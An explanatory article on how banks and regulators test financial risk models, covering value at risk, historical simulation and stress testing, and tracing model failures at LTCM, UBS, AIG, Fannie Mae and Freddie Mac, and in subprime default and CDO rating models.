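# Testing the risk models of large institutions under out-of-sample stress, and the regulatory record on model risk

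## What is a risk model, and what does it mean to test one outside its data?

Banks, insurers and other large institutions use quantitative models to value what they own, estimate possible losses, and decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. Developers fit most of these models to records of past prices, defaults or claims. Most of those records come from ordinary times, but the losses that threaten an institution mostly come in unusual ones. Since the 1990s, bank regulators have therefore considered whether institutions should test their models against conditions that the data do not contain, and to what extent they can.

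US regulators define a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used this definition in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011, SR 11-7). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2), which replaced the 2011 guidance, keeps the core definition but covers only "complex" methods and leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

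### Pricing models and risk models

A pricing model estimates what an asset or contract is worth. A fifteen-year option or a slice of a pool of mortgages may not have traded for months, so its owner has to work out a value from things that do have prices. A share in a large company doesn't need a pricing model, because the exchange publishes its price all day. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank capital, describes a pricing model as a function that takes pricing parameters and returns a value, or takes changes in "risk factors" such as interest rates and returns a change in value.

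A risk model uses data and assumptions to estimate possible losses, and it usually contains pricing models. In *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (2001), Matthew Pritsker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes the usual steps for a bank with tens of thousands of instruments. The modellers first relate the value of the instruments to a smaller set of risk factors. If an instrument's value does not move in proportion to the factors and the full calculation would take too long, they approximate the relationship. They then assume a probability distribution for the factors. A mistake at any of these steps affects the loss estimate.

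### How a bank computes value at risk

The best-known output of a risk model is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank expects to lose more than $10 million over the next day in only 1% of cases, its one-day VaR is $10 million. Some writers call this same number the 99% VaR and others call it the 1% VaR.

Historical simulation is the simplest way to calculate VaR. The bank takes its current portfolio and works out what that portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days, roughly a year. It sorts the 250 results from worst to best. Each day has a weight of 1/250, or 0.4%, so the two worst days account for 0.8% of the distribution and the three worst for 1.2%. The 1% point therefore falls on the third-worst loss, which is the VaR.

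The method is attractive mainly because it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it assumes that every day in the window is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, and market volatility comes in clusters. Pritsker shows that for a portfolio holding the S&P 500 index, the VaR on the day after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 was essentially the same as on the day of the crash. The crash became the worst loss in the window and moved the old second-worst loss down to third, where it replaced a loss of similar size. Over that October, the portfolio's losses exceeded its 5% VaR on 7 of 21 trading days, when about one would have been normal.

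Giving recent days more weight helps only partly. With enough extra weight on the latest day, the VaR of the index holder jumped at once. The VaR of a trader who had bet against the index did not change, even though both positions had become riskier, because the method estimates VaR from losses and the crash had brought that trader a huge profit. Pritsker uses such cases to separate two standards for a VaR model. The easier one is to be right on average over a long run of days, which a model can do while being badly wrong in the weeks that matter. The harder one is to be right on each day as risk changes.

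VaR also doesn't measure the size of the losses beyond it. In a 250-day window, the VaR is the same whether the two worst days lose 3% or 30%. Expected shortfall, or ES, addresses this by averaging the losses in the worst stated share of cases. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* prescribes a 97.5% ES for banks that use their own models to set market risk capital. With a year of daily data, that is an average of roughly the six worst days. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 97.5% ES and the 99% VaR are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. They diverge when extreme losses are larger or more common than the normal curve implies. But an ES computed from past returns includes only losses that are in the record.

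### Model risk and validation

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Federal Reserve and OCC named error and misuse as its two main sources in 2011. Their account of misuse includes two ways a model can end up outside the environment it was built for. A bank may deliberately apply it to a new product, or markets or customers may change while the model stays the same. A severe market shock is an example of the second, and it can make a model unsuitable for its use within days.

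Validation means checking whether a model does what its users need and where it stops doing so. Validators should have some independence from the model's builders. The cover letter to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), singled out benign periods as a time when validation is important, because loss estimates can then become too optimistic and the data may not reflect stressed conditions.

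### Which data to test on

Suppose a bank fits a VaR model to a thousand calm trading days. Its validators could test the model against four kinds of data, and the term "out of sample" can refer to more than one of them.

They could check how well the model fits the thousand days it was built on. This catches coding errors and badly chosen formulas, but a flexible enough model will fit its own data whether or not it has captured a pattern that lasts.

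The developers could set aside every fifth day before fitting the model, then test it on those days. Statisticians call these days a holdout sample. The test exposes a model that fits only the data used to build it. But the held-out days still come from the same calm period, and each falls between days the developers used for fitting.

They could wait a year and compare each day's forecast with the actual result. This is a backtest, and a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast is an exception. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, also uses the term "in-sample back-testing" for tests on the data used for development. The Federal Reserve and OCC, however, reserved the word "backtesting" for tests on a period that the developers had not used, and wrote that neither in-sample fit nor holdout results were a substitute for such a test. A backtest is a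 harder test than a holdout because conditions have had time to change, but the next year may happen to be calm too, in which case the backtest only repeats the holdout test on new data.

They could also test the model under an out-of-sample stress condition, meaning a severe state of markets or the economy that has no counterpart in the thousand days. A held-out day from a calm period is out of sample in the ordinary statistical sense, but it is nothing like a crash.

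### A worked example

Suppose a portfolio's daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1%. Losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the 99% VaR is 2.33% of the portfolio's value. The expected number of exceptions over 250 trading days is 2.5.

This model fits both the thousand days and the held-out days, and it will probably pass its backtest if the following year is equally calm. But if volatility rises to 4% while the VaR stays at 2.33%, the VaR threshold will be only 0.58 standard deviations from the average (2.33 divided by 4), down from 2.33. A normal variable falls more than 0.58 standard deviations below its average about 28% of the time, so the bank should expect about 70 exceptions in 250 days.

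| Actual daily volatility | Chance of a loss above 2.33% | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Correct 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.5 | 2.33% |
| 1.5% | 6% | 15 | 3.49% |
| 2% | 12% | 31 | 4.65% |
| 3% | 22% | 55 | 6.98% |
| 4% | 28% | 70 | 9.31% |

The average loss on an exception day also rises, from about 2.7% in the calm regime to about 4.8% at 4% volatility.

The model failed because it assumed that volatility would stay the same. The calm data could not test that assumption, because volatility never changed in it. The bell curve and the estimate of 1% were both right, and more calm data would only have made the estimate more precise. The Basel Committee acknowledged this general problem in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), when it brought VaR models into capital rules. It said that volatilities and correlations can shift, and that no VaR model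 "will be immune from this type of problem", because all of them estimate future risk from past markets.

A real bank would keep re-estimating its VaR rather than leave it at 2.33% for a year, so it would have fewer than 70 exceptions. But the estimate would catch up slowly. Fifty days into the new regime, historical simulation that sets VaR at the third-worst loss of the past 250 days would typically give a little over 6%, when the correct figure is 9.31%. A backtest would detect the problem sooner, though still after the bank had taken the losses. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 framework, ten exceptions create a presumption that the model is faulty, and with a 28% chance of an exception each day, ten take about 36 trading days.

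### Three practices called "stress testing"

The term "stress test" covers three different exercises, and one can go well when another would go badly.

The oldest sense of "stress test" in banking concerns a portfolio. In 2001 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) described a typical stress test as an estimate of how the value of a firm's portfolio would change if a particular market event occurred. The Committee on the Global Financial System, a central bank group that surveyed the practice at the time, wrote of "exceptional but plausible events". For example, a bank might estimate what it would lose if the price moves of October 1987 happened again tomorrow. Its staff would feed those moves through the bank's pricing models, which the exercise takes as given, and add up the losses.

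In a model stress test, staff feed the model extreme inputs or assumptions to find where it becomes unreliable. For example, a position might lose $1 million for each 1% fall in the market, plus $50,000 times the square of the percentage fall. To save computing time, the bank's risk model uses only the proportional part. For a 1% fall, this shortcut gives a loss of $1 million when the true loss is $1.05 million, a small error. For a 20% fall, it gives $20 million when the true loss is $40 million. A portfolio stress test that used the shortcut would report the $20 million loss, which would seem like a prudent estimate. A model stress test would compare the shortcut with the full formula at a 20% fall and show that the shortcut is unreliable for a fall that large.

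That check works because a better formula exists to compare against, and the volatility example has none. Someone can enter 4% volatility into the VaR formula and correctly get 9.31%, which usefully shows that the output is proportional to the assumed volatility. But the calculation doesn't show how likely 4% volatility is, or whether returns would still follow a bell curve if it occurred.

Supervisory stress tests assess banks' capital. A regulator estimates each bank's losses, revenue and capital in a hypothetical recession or market shock. In its latest annual test of 32 large banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that losses would exceed $708 billion and that the banks' aggregate capital would fall by 1.6 percentage points but stay above the required minimum. A bank with poor models and plenty of capital can pass, so a pass is weak evidence about the bank's own models. The regulator's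 estimates also come from models, which need testing too.

### Accurate under stress, or honest about limits?

People who say institutions should validate their models against out-of-sample stress may mean either of two things, and the case for one is much stronger than for the other.

They may want the model's VaR to be about right in the crash as well as before it. In the worked example, the bank would have to know about the 4% in advance. The Basel Committee did not ask for that in 1996. It wrote that nearly all models may fail to predict an unexpected bout of high volatility, and that such an episode does not necessarily mean a bank should redesign its model.

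Or they may want only that the institution know where the model stops working and act on that knowledge, which doesn't require forecasting the crash. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for something close to this in 2011. They said that if tests suggest a model is unreliable in some circumstances, management should consider changing it, relying on it less, limiting its use or building another. For the VaR model above, a validator could record that the 2.33% estimate holds only while volatility stays near 1% and that exceptions rise sixfold at 1.5%, and have the bank cut positions or switch to a more conservative estimate once volatility passes that level.

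A safety margin taken from the same model is a poor substitute for this work. In the example, moving from a 99% to a 99.9% VaR raises the figure from 2.33% to 3.09%. The model predicts losses above that level on one day in 1,000, but at 4% volatility they would occur on about 55 days in 250. The 2011 guidance warns more generally that an extreme point on a distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong.

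The Basel Committee has banks estimate losses from defaults in their trading books at the 99.9% level over one year, a loss they should exceed once in a thousand years. It accepts that standard backtesting cannot directly validate such a model, so banks must rely more heavily on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios, and must not limit these to past events.

Even the modest demand is hard to meet, because somebody has to think of the condition in advance. For example, a trigger based on volatility would not detect that a portfolio's hedges had stopped moving with the positions they protect.

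## What went wrong with trading and pricing models in 1998 and in 2007 to 2009?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund (a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people), nearly went bankrupt in the late summer of 1998 because its hedges stopped working. LTCM was known for convergence trades. It would buy a bond that looked cheap, sell short a similar one that looked expensive (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later), and wait for the price gap to close. A general rise in interest rates would hurt one side of the trade and help the other by about as much, so each trade seemed to carry little risk. Each trade also earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the returns worthwhile.

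### LTCM's trades lost money together

At the end of August 1998 LTCM held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. These figures come from *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the US authorities' account of the episode. The fund also had futures, swaps and options with a combined face value above $1.4 trillion. LTCM had maintained that its portfolio was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 index without borrowing, and almost uncorrelated with share prices.

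On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and declared a moratorium on debt payments. Investors around the world sold risky and hard-to-trade assets and bought safe ones, so the price gaps that LTCM had bet on widened in many markets at once. The fund began August with $4.1 billion of capital and lost $1.8 billion, or 44%, during the month. If the comparison with the S&P 500 had been right, and the index's volatility is assumed to be 15% to 20% a year, that loss would be a move of roughly 8 to 10 standard deviations.

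A portfolio's risk depends heavily on whether its trades move together. If a portfolio has 100 independent trades, each with a monthly standard deviation of $10 million, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the portfolio's standard deviation is $100 million. If every pair of trades has a correlation of 0.3, it is about $550 million, and if they all move as one, it is $1 billion. Each trade's own risk is the same in all three cases. As the Working Group put it, LTCM was diversified across global markets but not "very well diversified as to strategy", because nearly everything it owned was a bet that spreads would narrow.

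Apart from the problem with correlation, losses in individual markets far exceeded what was likely according to models fitted to calmer years. The models also assumed that LTCM could sell. In several futures markets the fund held more than 5% of all outstanding contracts, and in a few well over 10%, so it could not get out quickly without pushing prices further against itself. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

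The Working Group did not know how large a margin of error LTCM's partners had allowed for, so it relied heavily on the outcome to judge their models. For the banks in the 2007 to 2009 crisis, there is a daily record.

### Bank VaR before and during the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the one-day 1% VaR of five large US banks with the banks' trading results. Both economists worked at the Federal Reserve Board, which had the confidential data. They also built a comparison model for each bank from its past trading results. The table gives the share of trading days with exceptions, which should be 1%.

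| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before June 2007 | Bank's own VaR, from June 2007 | Comparison model, from June 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The crisis rates equal 7 to 25 exceptions in a 250-day year, compared with a normal 2.5. On 1% of days, bank 2 lost more than about 12 times its average VaR.

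Before the crisis, by contrast, VaR was too high, at roughly double the loss it was supposed to estimate. This was partly because the trading results included fees and interest, which are normally positive, while VaR covered only the positions. Anyone counting exceptions in 2006 would have concluded that the banks were being careful.

Exceptions in the crisis also came in clusters, because VaR rose far too slowly. The banks used between one and five years of market history, about three on average, and the data were typically about a month behind. O'Brien and Szerszen's comparison model is of a kind called GARCH, which updates its volatility estimate every day:

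tomorrow's variance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × today's variance + *b*₂ × (today's surprise)²

Suppose the three coefficients are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, and volatility starts at 1%. A 4% loss then raises the estimated variance overnight from 1 to 2.2, which raises volatility to about 1.5% and the 99% VaR from 2.33% to about 3.5%. The VaR from a three-year historical simulation hardly changes, because the loss adds only one bad day out of 750.

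The comparison model drew on no more crisis data than the banks' models did, so where it did better, the banks' trouble came partly from their method and not only from their calm data. A bank could have discovered this in 2006 by feeding its VaR system an artificial jump in volatility and timing the response. But the comparison model produced more than twice the intended number of exceptions at every bank, and it overreacted to single large losses. It also couldn't show which positions were dangerous, because it used only a bank's total trading result. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated expected shortfall, and in the crisis their estimates were well below the average loss on exception days.

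O'Brien and a co-author had already found the same pattern at six large banks after the Russian default of 1998. VaR was too high in normal times, and then exceptions came in a cluster. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), a later version of the crisis study, found that VaR was too conservative again once the crisis had passed.

Some banks also used a market index as a proxy for their exposure to an individual company, which was a weakness. An index of a hundred bonds barely falls when one issuer collapses, so this method understates VaR for a bank that holds that issuer's bonds. The evidence that this mattered in 2007 is weaker than the evidence that slow updating did.

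### How unlikely is a 25-standard-deviation loss?

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, announced that the bank's GEO hedge fund had lost 27% since the start of the year. He said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a normal distribution, a daily loss of 5 standard deviations or more should occur about once in 13,900 years, a loss of 7 or more about once in 3.1 billion years, and a loss of 25 or more about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They wrote that investors could regard the bank's managers as either incredibly unlucky or just incompetent.

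The tiny probability a model gives for an extreme loss is conditional on the model being right, and nobody is ever sure enough of a model to rely on a probability that small. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, makes this point with Bayes' rule in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), about LTCM partners who blamed their fund's collapse on a "10 sigma" event. Someone might start out 99.9999% sure that returns are normal, and think that if they aren't, a loss this size has a 1 in 10,000 chance on any day. Under the normal model, the chance is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. After one such loss, weighting each chance by the initial belief behind it puts the odds against the normal model at about 13 trillion to one.

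Defenders of the banks could reply that real returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than under a normal curve. Under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, a loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 300 years, which is rare but not absurd. Dowd and colleagues therefore dismiss this reply too quickly when they call it "true but irrelevant", arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave an impossible event.

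The fat-tailed curve still doesn't justify the model that Goldman used, and it doesn't explain losses of this size "several days in a row". Under that curve, if days are independent, two such losses on consecutive days should occur about once in 20 million years. Much more likely, volatility had jumped and the estimate had not caught up. If true volatility was ten times the estimate, a reported 25-standard-deviation move was a 2.5-standard-deviation move, and several of those in a bad week would not be surprising.

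### UBS and AIG: risks that the models left out

The largest losses of the crisis were in assets that hardly traded and had no daily record to check. UBS, the Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of that came from "super senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). A CDO is a security backed by a pool of other debts, here mostly bonds backed by subprime mortgages. The super senior slice is the last to take losses. UBS held $50 billion of these slices just before the crisis.

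UBS kept the slices because they yielded too little to attract outside investors. Its managers considered them almost free of risk, since they had a AAA rating, came with hedges and belonged to a market the managers thought was very liquid. A credit rating is an opinion about default, but UBS was in effect using it as a guide to what the slices would sell for. The Banking Commission found that UBS's stress scenarios were "far too optimistic" and that the bank did not know the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

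Another part of the losses began with a precaution, which UBS described in its report to shareholders and Varma highlights in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*. In 2002 UBS's credit risk staff downgraded Japan, so the unit that managed the bank's cash reserve had to cut its holdings of Japanese government bonds, and it began buying US asset-backed securities. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reported that this portfolio accounted for about 10% of the $18.7 billion of write-downs UBS had taken by the end of 2007.

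The pricing model used by AIG, a US insurer, may have been reasonably careful within its scope. AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a debt defaults, on super senior CDO slices. The finance professor Gary Gorton built the model, which Forster (2010), an AIG executive, described in testimony to the official crisis inquiry. It took the ratings of the underlying bonds, lowered some of them, assumed low recoveries after default, and used default rates from a recession worse than any since the Second World War. AIG then insured only losses above the level that the model indicated was safe, plus a further cushion.

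But buyers of these swaps could usually demand collateral if the insured security fell in value or if AIG's credit rating fell. AIG also had to report the swaps at market value. A press account reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG* states that the model was not designed to measure the risk of collateral demands or of falls in the swaps' market value, and that AIG knew this.

Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion slice and its market price drops to 70% of face value. The buyer can then ask for up to $300 million in cash, even if no mortgage bond in the pool has defaulted. AIG gets the money back if the price recovers in five years, but it needs the $300 million this week. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission records that in August 2008 an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed such margin calls among six concerns about the company, along with losses from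 its securities lending. The US government rescued AIG the following month.

Joseph Cassano, who had run AIG's swaps business, later told the inquiry that the portfolio was "standing the test of time", as The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss* reported. This was too generous, because some of AIG's mortgage investments eventually lost principal. The company would still have run out of cash even if he had been entirely right.

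### Which of these failures could testing have reached?

| Type of failure | Clearest case | Test available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Calm data | Bank VaR in 2007 | Raise volatility suddenly and time the response |
| Missing risk | AIG's collateral calls | Check the model against every payment the contract can require |
| Wrong assumption about joint moves | LTCM | Recalculate with all the spread trades losing together |
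| Poor proxies for prices | UBS's reliance on AAA ratings | Ask what a buyer would pay, and compare with similar assets that do trade |
| Ignored warnings | UBS in 2006 and 2007 | None, since managers already had the information |

AIG's omission was the easiest to find. It required no statistics, only a validator who read the contracts and had the standing to object. LTCM's assumption would have been nearly as easy to test, but the result would have been harder to act on. Almost any fund with that much borrowing would fail a test in which every trade loses at once, so someone has to decide how bad a scenario is worth preparing for.

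That decision is usually based on data from the same calm period as the model. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave an example in a speech (Haldane (2009), in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*). The UK regulator required banks to simulate a stress of the kind that comes once in 25 years. In 2007, the worst fall in GDP over the previous 25 years was 1.4%, but in data going back to 1857, the average 1-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. Monthly share returns had a standard deviation of 4.1% both in the decade before the crisis and in the record since the 1690s, but the long record contained far more extreme months, so checking volatility alone would not have revealed the difference.

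Proxies are harder to test because, when an asset has no recent trades, a tester can show that a proxy is doubtful but can't say what the right price is.

UBS had plenty of warnings. Some competitors were already cutting back their mortgage securities business in the third quarter of 2006. Risk.net, summarising the shareholder report in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, noted that the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime in 2007 while its CDO and mortgage desks asked for higher risk limits. Managers were already discounting such warnings and would probably have discounted another alarming test result too.

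### Did incentives matter more than models?

If managers discounted the warnings, the models may not have been the real problem. Haldane describes a pre-crisis meeting at which the Bank of England and the UK regulator asked banks why the stresses they tested were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests and show them to management, because in a shock that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank. When officials later asked how a severe recession would affect them, some banks said a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage regulation rather than risk.

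This is good evidence about stress testing at British banks, though much of it comes from one unnamed person in one meeting. It is weaker as an account of the whole crisis, and Haldane does not present it as one. The speech gives as much weight to "disaster myopia", the habit of treating old disasters as impossible, and to the way losses spread between firms.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no sign that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and on talks with the people responsible, who had reason to describe their mistakes as honest. Still, those people kept adding super senior slices in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that they thought the slices were safe, although a trader paid on that year's profit might have added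 them anyway.

Incentives can also distort decisions without anyone being cynical. Until the summer of 2007, UBS lent money internally to all its businesses on the same cheap terms, however risky or hard to sell the assets they bought. That made a low-yielding AAA slice look profitable. Managers tolerated this because they trusted the bank's risk controls to catch any excess, so the bad incentive survived partly because of misplaced faith in the models.

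Incentives explain LTCM's failure least well. Its partners lost most of their own money in the fund, and no government money paid for the rescue. The Working Group noted that the partners earned fees on returns, which gave them a reason to borrow more. But people with that much to lose would presumably have wanted to know that their trades could all fail together, and they could have learned this from a test. AIG's managers, by contrast, sold the swaps even though they already knew what their model left out.

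## Would out-of-sample stress tests have exposed the mortgage models?

For US mortgages, researchers have come fairly close to rerunning the years before the crisis with better tests in place, because detailed loan records survive and one regulator had published its whole model.

### How OFHEO tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities backed by them. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at two Federal Reserve Banks, rebuilt a large part of that test to find out why it failed.

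OFHEO took almost ten years to develop its stress test, which came into force in 2002. Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors, writing in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, concluded that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

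To pass OFHEO's stress test, a company needed enough capital to stay solvent through ten bad years, plus 30% for management and operations risk. OFHEO assumed a path for interest rates and house prices, then used a statistical model to project how many borrowers would default or repay early in each quarter. The agency set the losses on defaults against the companies' fee income and discounted the result to the present.

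The law also determined how bad the ten years should be. OFHEO had to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two years in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and 14.9% of those loans defaulted within ten years. It then applied that region's house prices from 1984 to 1993 to the whole country.

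On OFHEO's path, house prices rose 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak. In the actual crash, national prices fell almost 18%. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house. On OFHEO's path, the house rises to $204,000 and then falls to about $181,600, so the family can still clear the loan by selling, even if it has repaid nothing. After an immediate 18% fall, the house is worth $164,000, which is less than the loan, so the family can't clear it by selling if someone loses a job.

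OFHEO fitted the default model to a 10% sample of mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. The main predictors included the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio), and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO never re-estimated the model while the rule was in force.

### Was the model wrong, or the scenario?

Frame and colleagues focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They first gave the original model the true path of house prices and interest rates, so that no error could come from the scenario. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of borrowers would default over two years. The actual figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

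They then re-estimated the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which cut the errors after 2006 by about half. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely. Finally, they added variables such as local unemployment, county house prices and credit scores. This version captured the sharp rise in defaults but then predicted too many. Unemployment and county prices accounted for most of the improvement, while credit scores and loan documentation made little difference.

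Each version was then run through the ten-year stress. By law, the companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. The table shows when the stress test would first have required more than that for these mortgages.

| Default model | OFHEO's house-price path | Actual path after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Q4 2007 | About the start of 2007 |
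| Re-estimated, with added variables | Q2 2007 | Q3 2006 |

A harsher price path or re-estimating the model would each have brought the warning forward by three quarters. Re-estimating with the added variables would have gained five quarters, and both changes together would have gained two years. Re-estimation is routine maintenance that doesn't require anyone to imagine a crash, so a good part of this failure had little to do with out-of-sample stress.

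Even the best version implies that if the same crash had come two years earlier, the companies would have survived it with no capital at all. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and trace it to OFHEO's assumption of "no new business", meaning that the test covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had considered the issue in 2002 and advised against adding future loans, because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative". A harsher price path would not have fixed this, so someone had to object to the design of the test.

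### When lenders change, the model goes out of date

Over the 2000s, lenders securitised more and more subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit), selling them to be pooled into securities. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common. The model resembled one that the rating agency Standard & Poor's used, with predictors such as credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type. The researchers then used it to predict how many borrowers with loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

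The model predicted too few defaults for every year's loans, and the gap grew. Of the 2004 loans, 13.9% defaulted, compared with a prediction of about 6%. House prices were still rising when most of those borrowers defaulted, so a crash can't explain the error. For the later loans, the researchers also refitted the model on all loans up to the previous year, and then gave it the actual change in house prices over the following two years. The table shows how far actual defaults exceeded predictions, in percentage points.

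| Year of loan | Model from 1997–2000 | Refitted through the previous year | Refitted, with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

If anything, the refitted figures overstate how well the model would have performed. The two-year record of a loan made in 2005 wasn't complete until 2007, so a lender in 2006 would have had less data.

Rajan and colleagues attribute the remaining error to lenders that stopped collecting some information about their loans. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or the house appraisal inflated. An investor who buys the loan can't verify these things and pays according to the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, so a lender that plans to sell has little reason to look into them. As a result, a borrower with a given score in 2006 was a worse risk than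 one with the same score in 1998. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version, describes lenders as choosing loans that look good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones suggest a weaker borrower.

The errors fit this explanation. They were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, about whom a lender's private knowledge matters most, and from 2003 they were larger for loans with little documentation. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which is consistent with lenders coming to rely on little else. When the researchers fitted the model to the earliest loans with little documentation and predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

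Securitisation is probably not the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Even after 2008, when private securitisation of mortgages had almost disappeared, the models failed on loans from years they had not been fitted to. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, failed too. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that the link between what a lender sees when making a loan and what later happens to the borrower varies over time.

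The two studies also disagree about a popular remedy, which is to train the models on a longer history. Rajan and colleagues warn that this can make matters worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the conventional models more stable, although it did little for the random forest. Neither result suggests that more data alone would make the models safe.

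### How small errors reached AAA securities

Banks turned many of these loans into CDOs, so the next question is how far an error in the default rate would spread. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, start with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of default, in which case it pays nothing, and otherwise it pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so the senior claim fails only if both bonds default. If *p* is each bond's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between the two defaults, then:

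chance that both default = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and no correlation, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance is 2.8%. If *p* also rises to 15%, it is 4.8%, almost five times the original estimate. With perfect correlation and *p* at 10%, pooling does not reduce the risk, and the senior claim is exactly as risky as the bonds.

Rating agencies had very little room for errors of this size. The ten grades from AAA to the weakest investment grade covered annual default rates from about 0.02% to 0.75% in the historical figures that the agency Fitch used.

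Banks also pooled slices of existing CDOs into new ones, called CDO-squareds. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and creditors recovered half of what they were owed on a bond that defaulted. The correlation was 20% between bonds in the same CDO and zero between bonds in different ones. In each CDO, the junior slice absorbed the first 6% of losses, the middle slice the next 6%, and the senior slice the rest. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle slices into a CDO-squared and divided it the same way.

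| Slice | Original assumptions | Correlation 40% | Correlation 60% | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Too low to rate |

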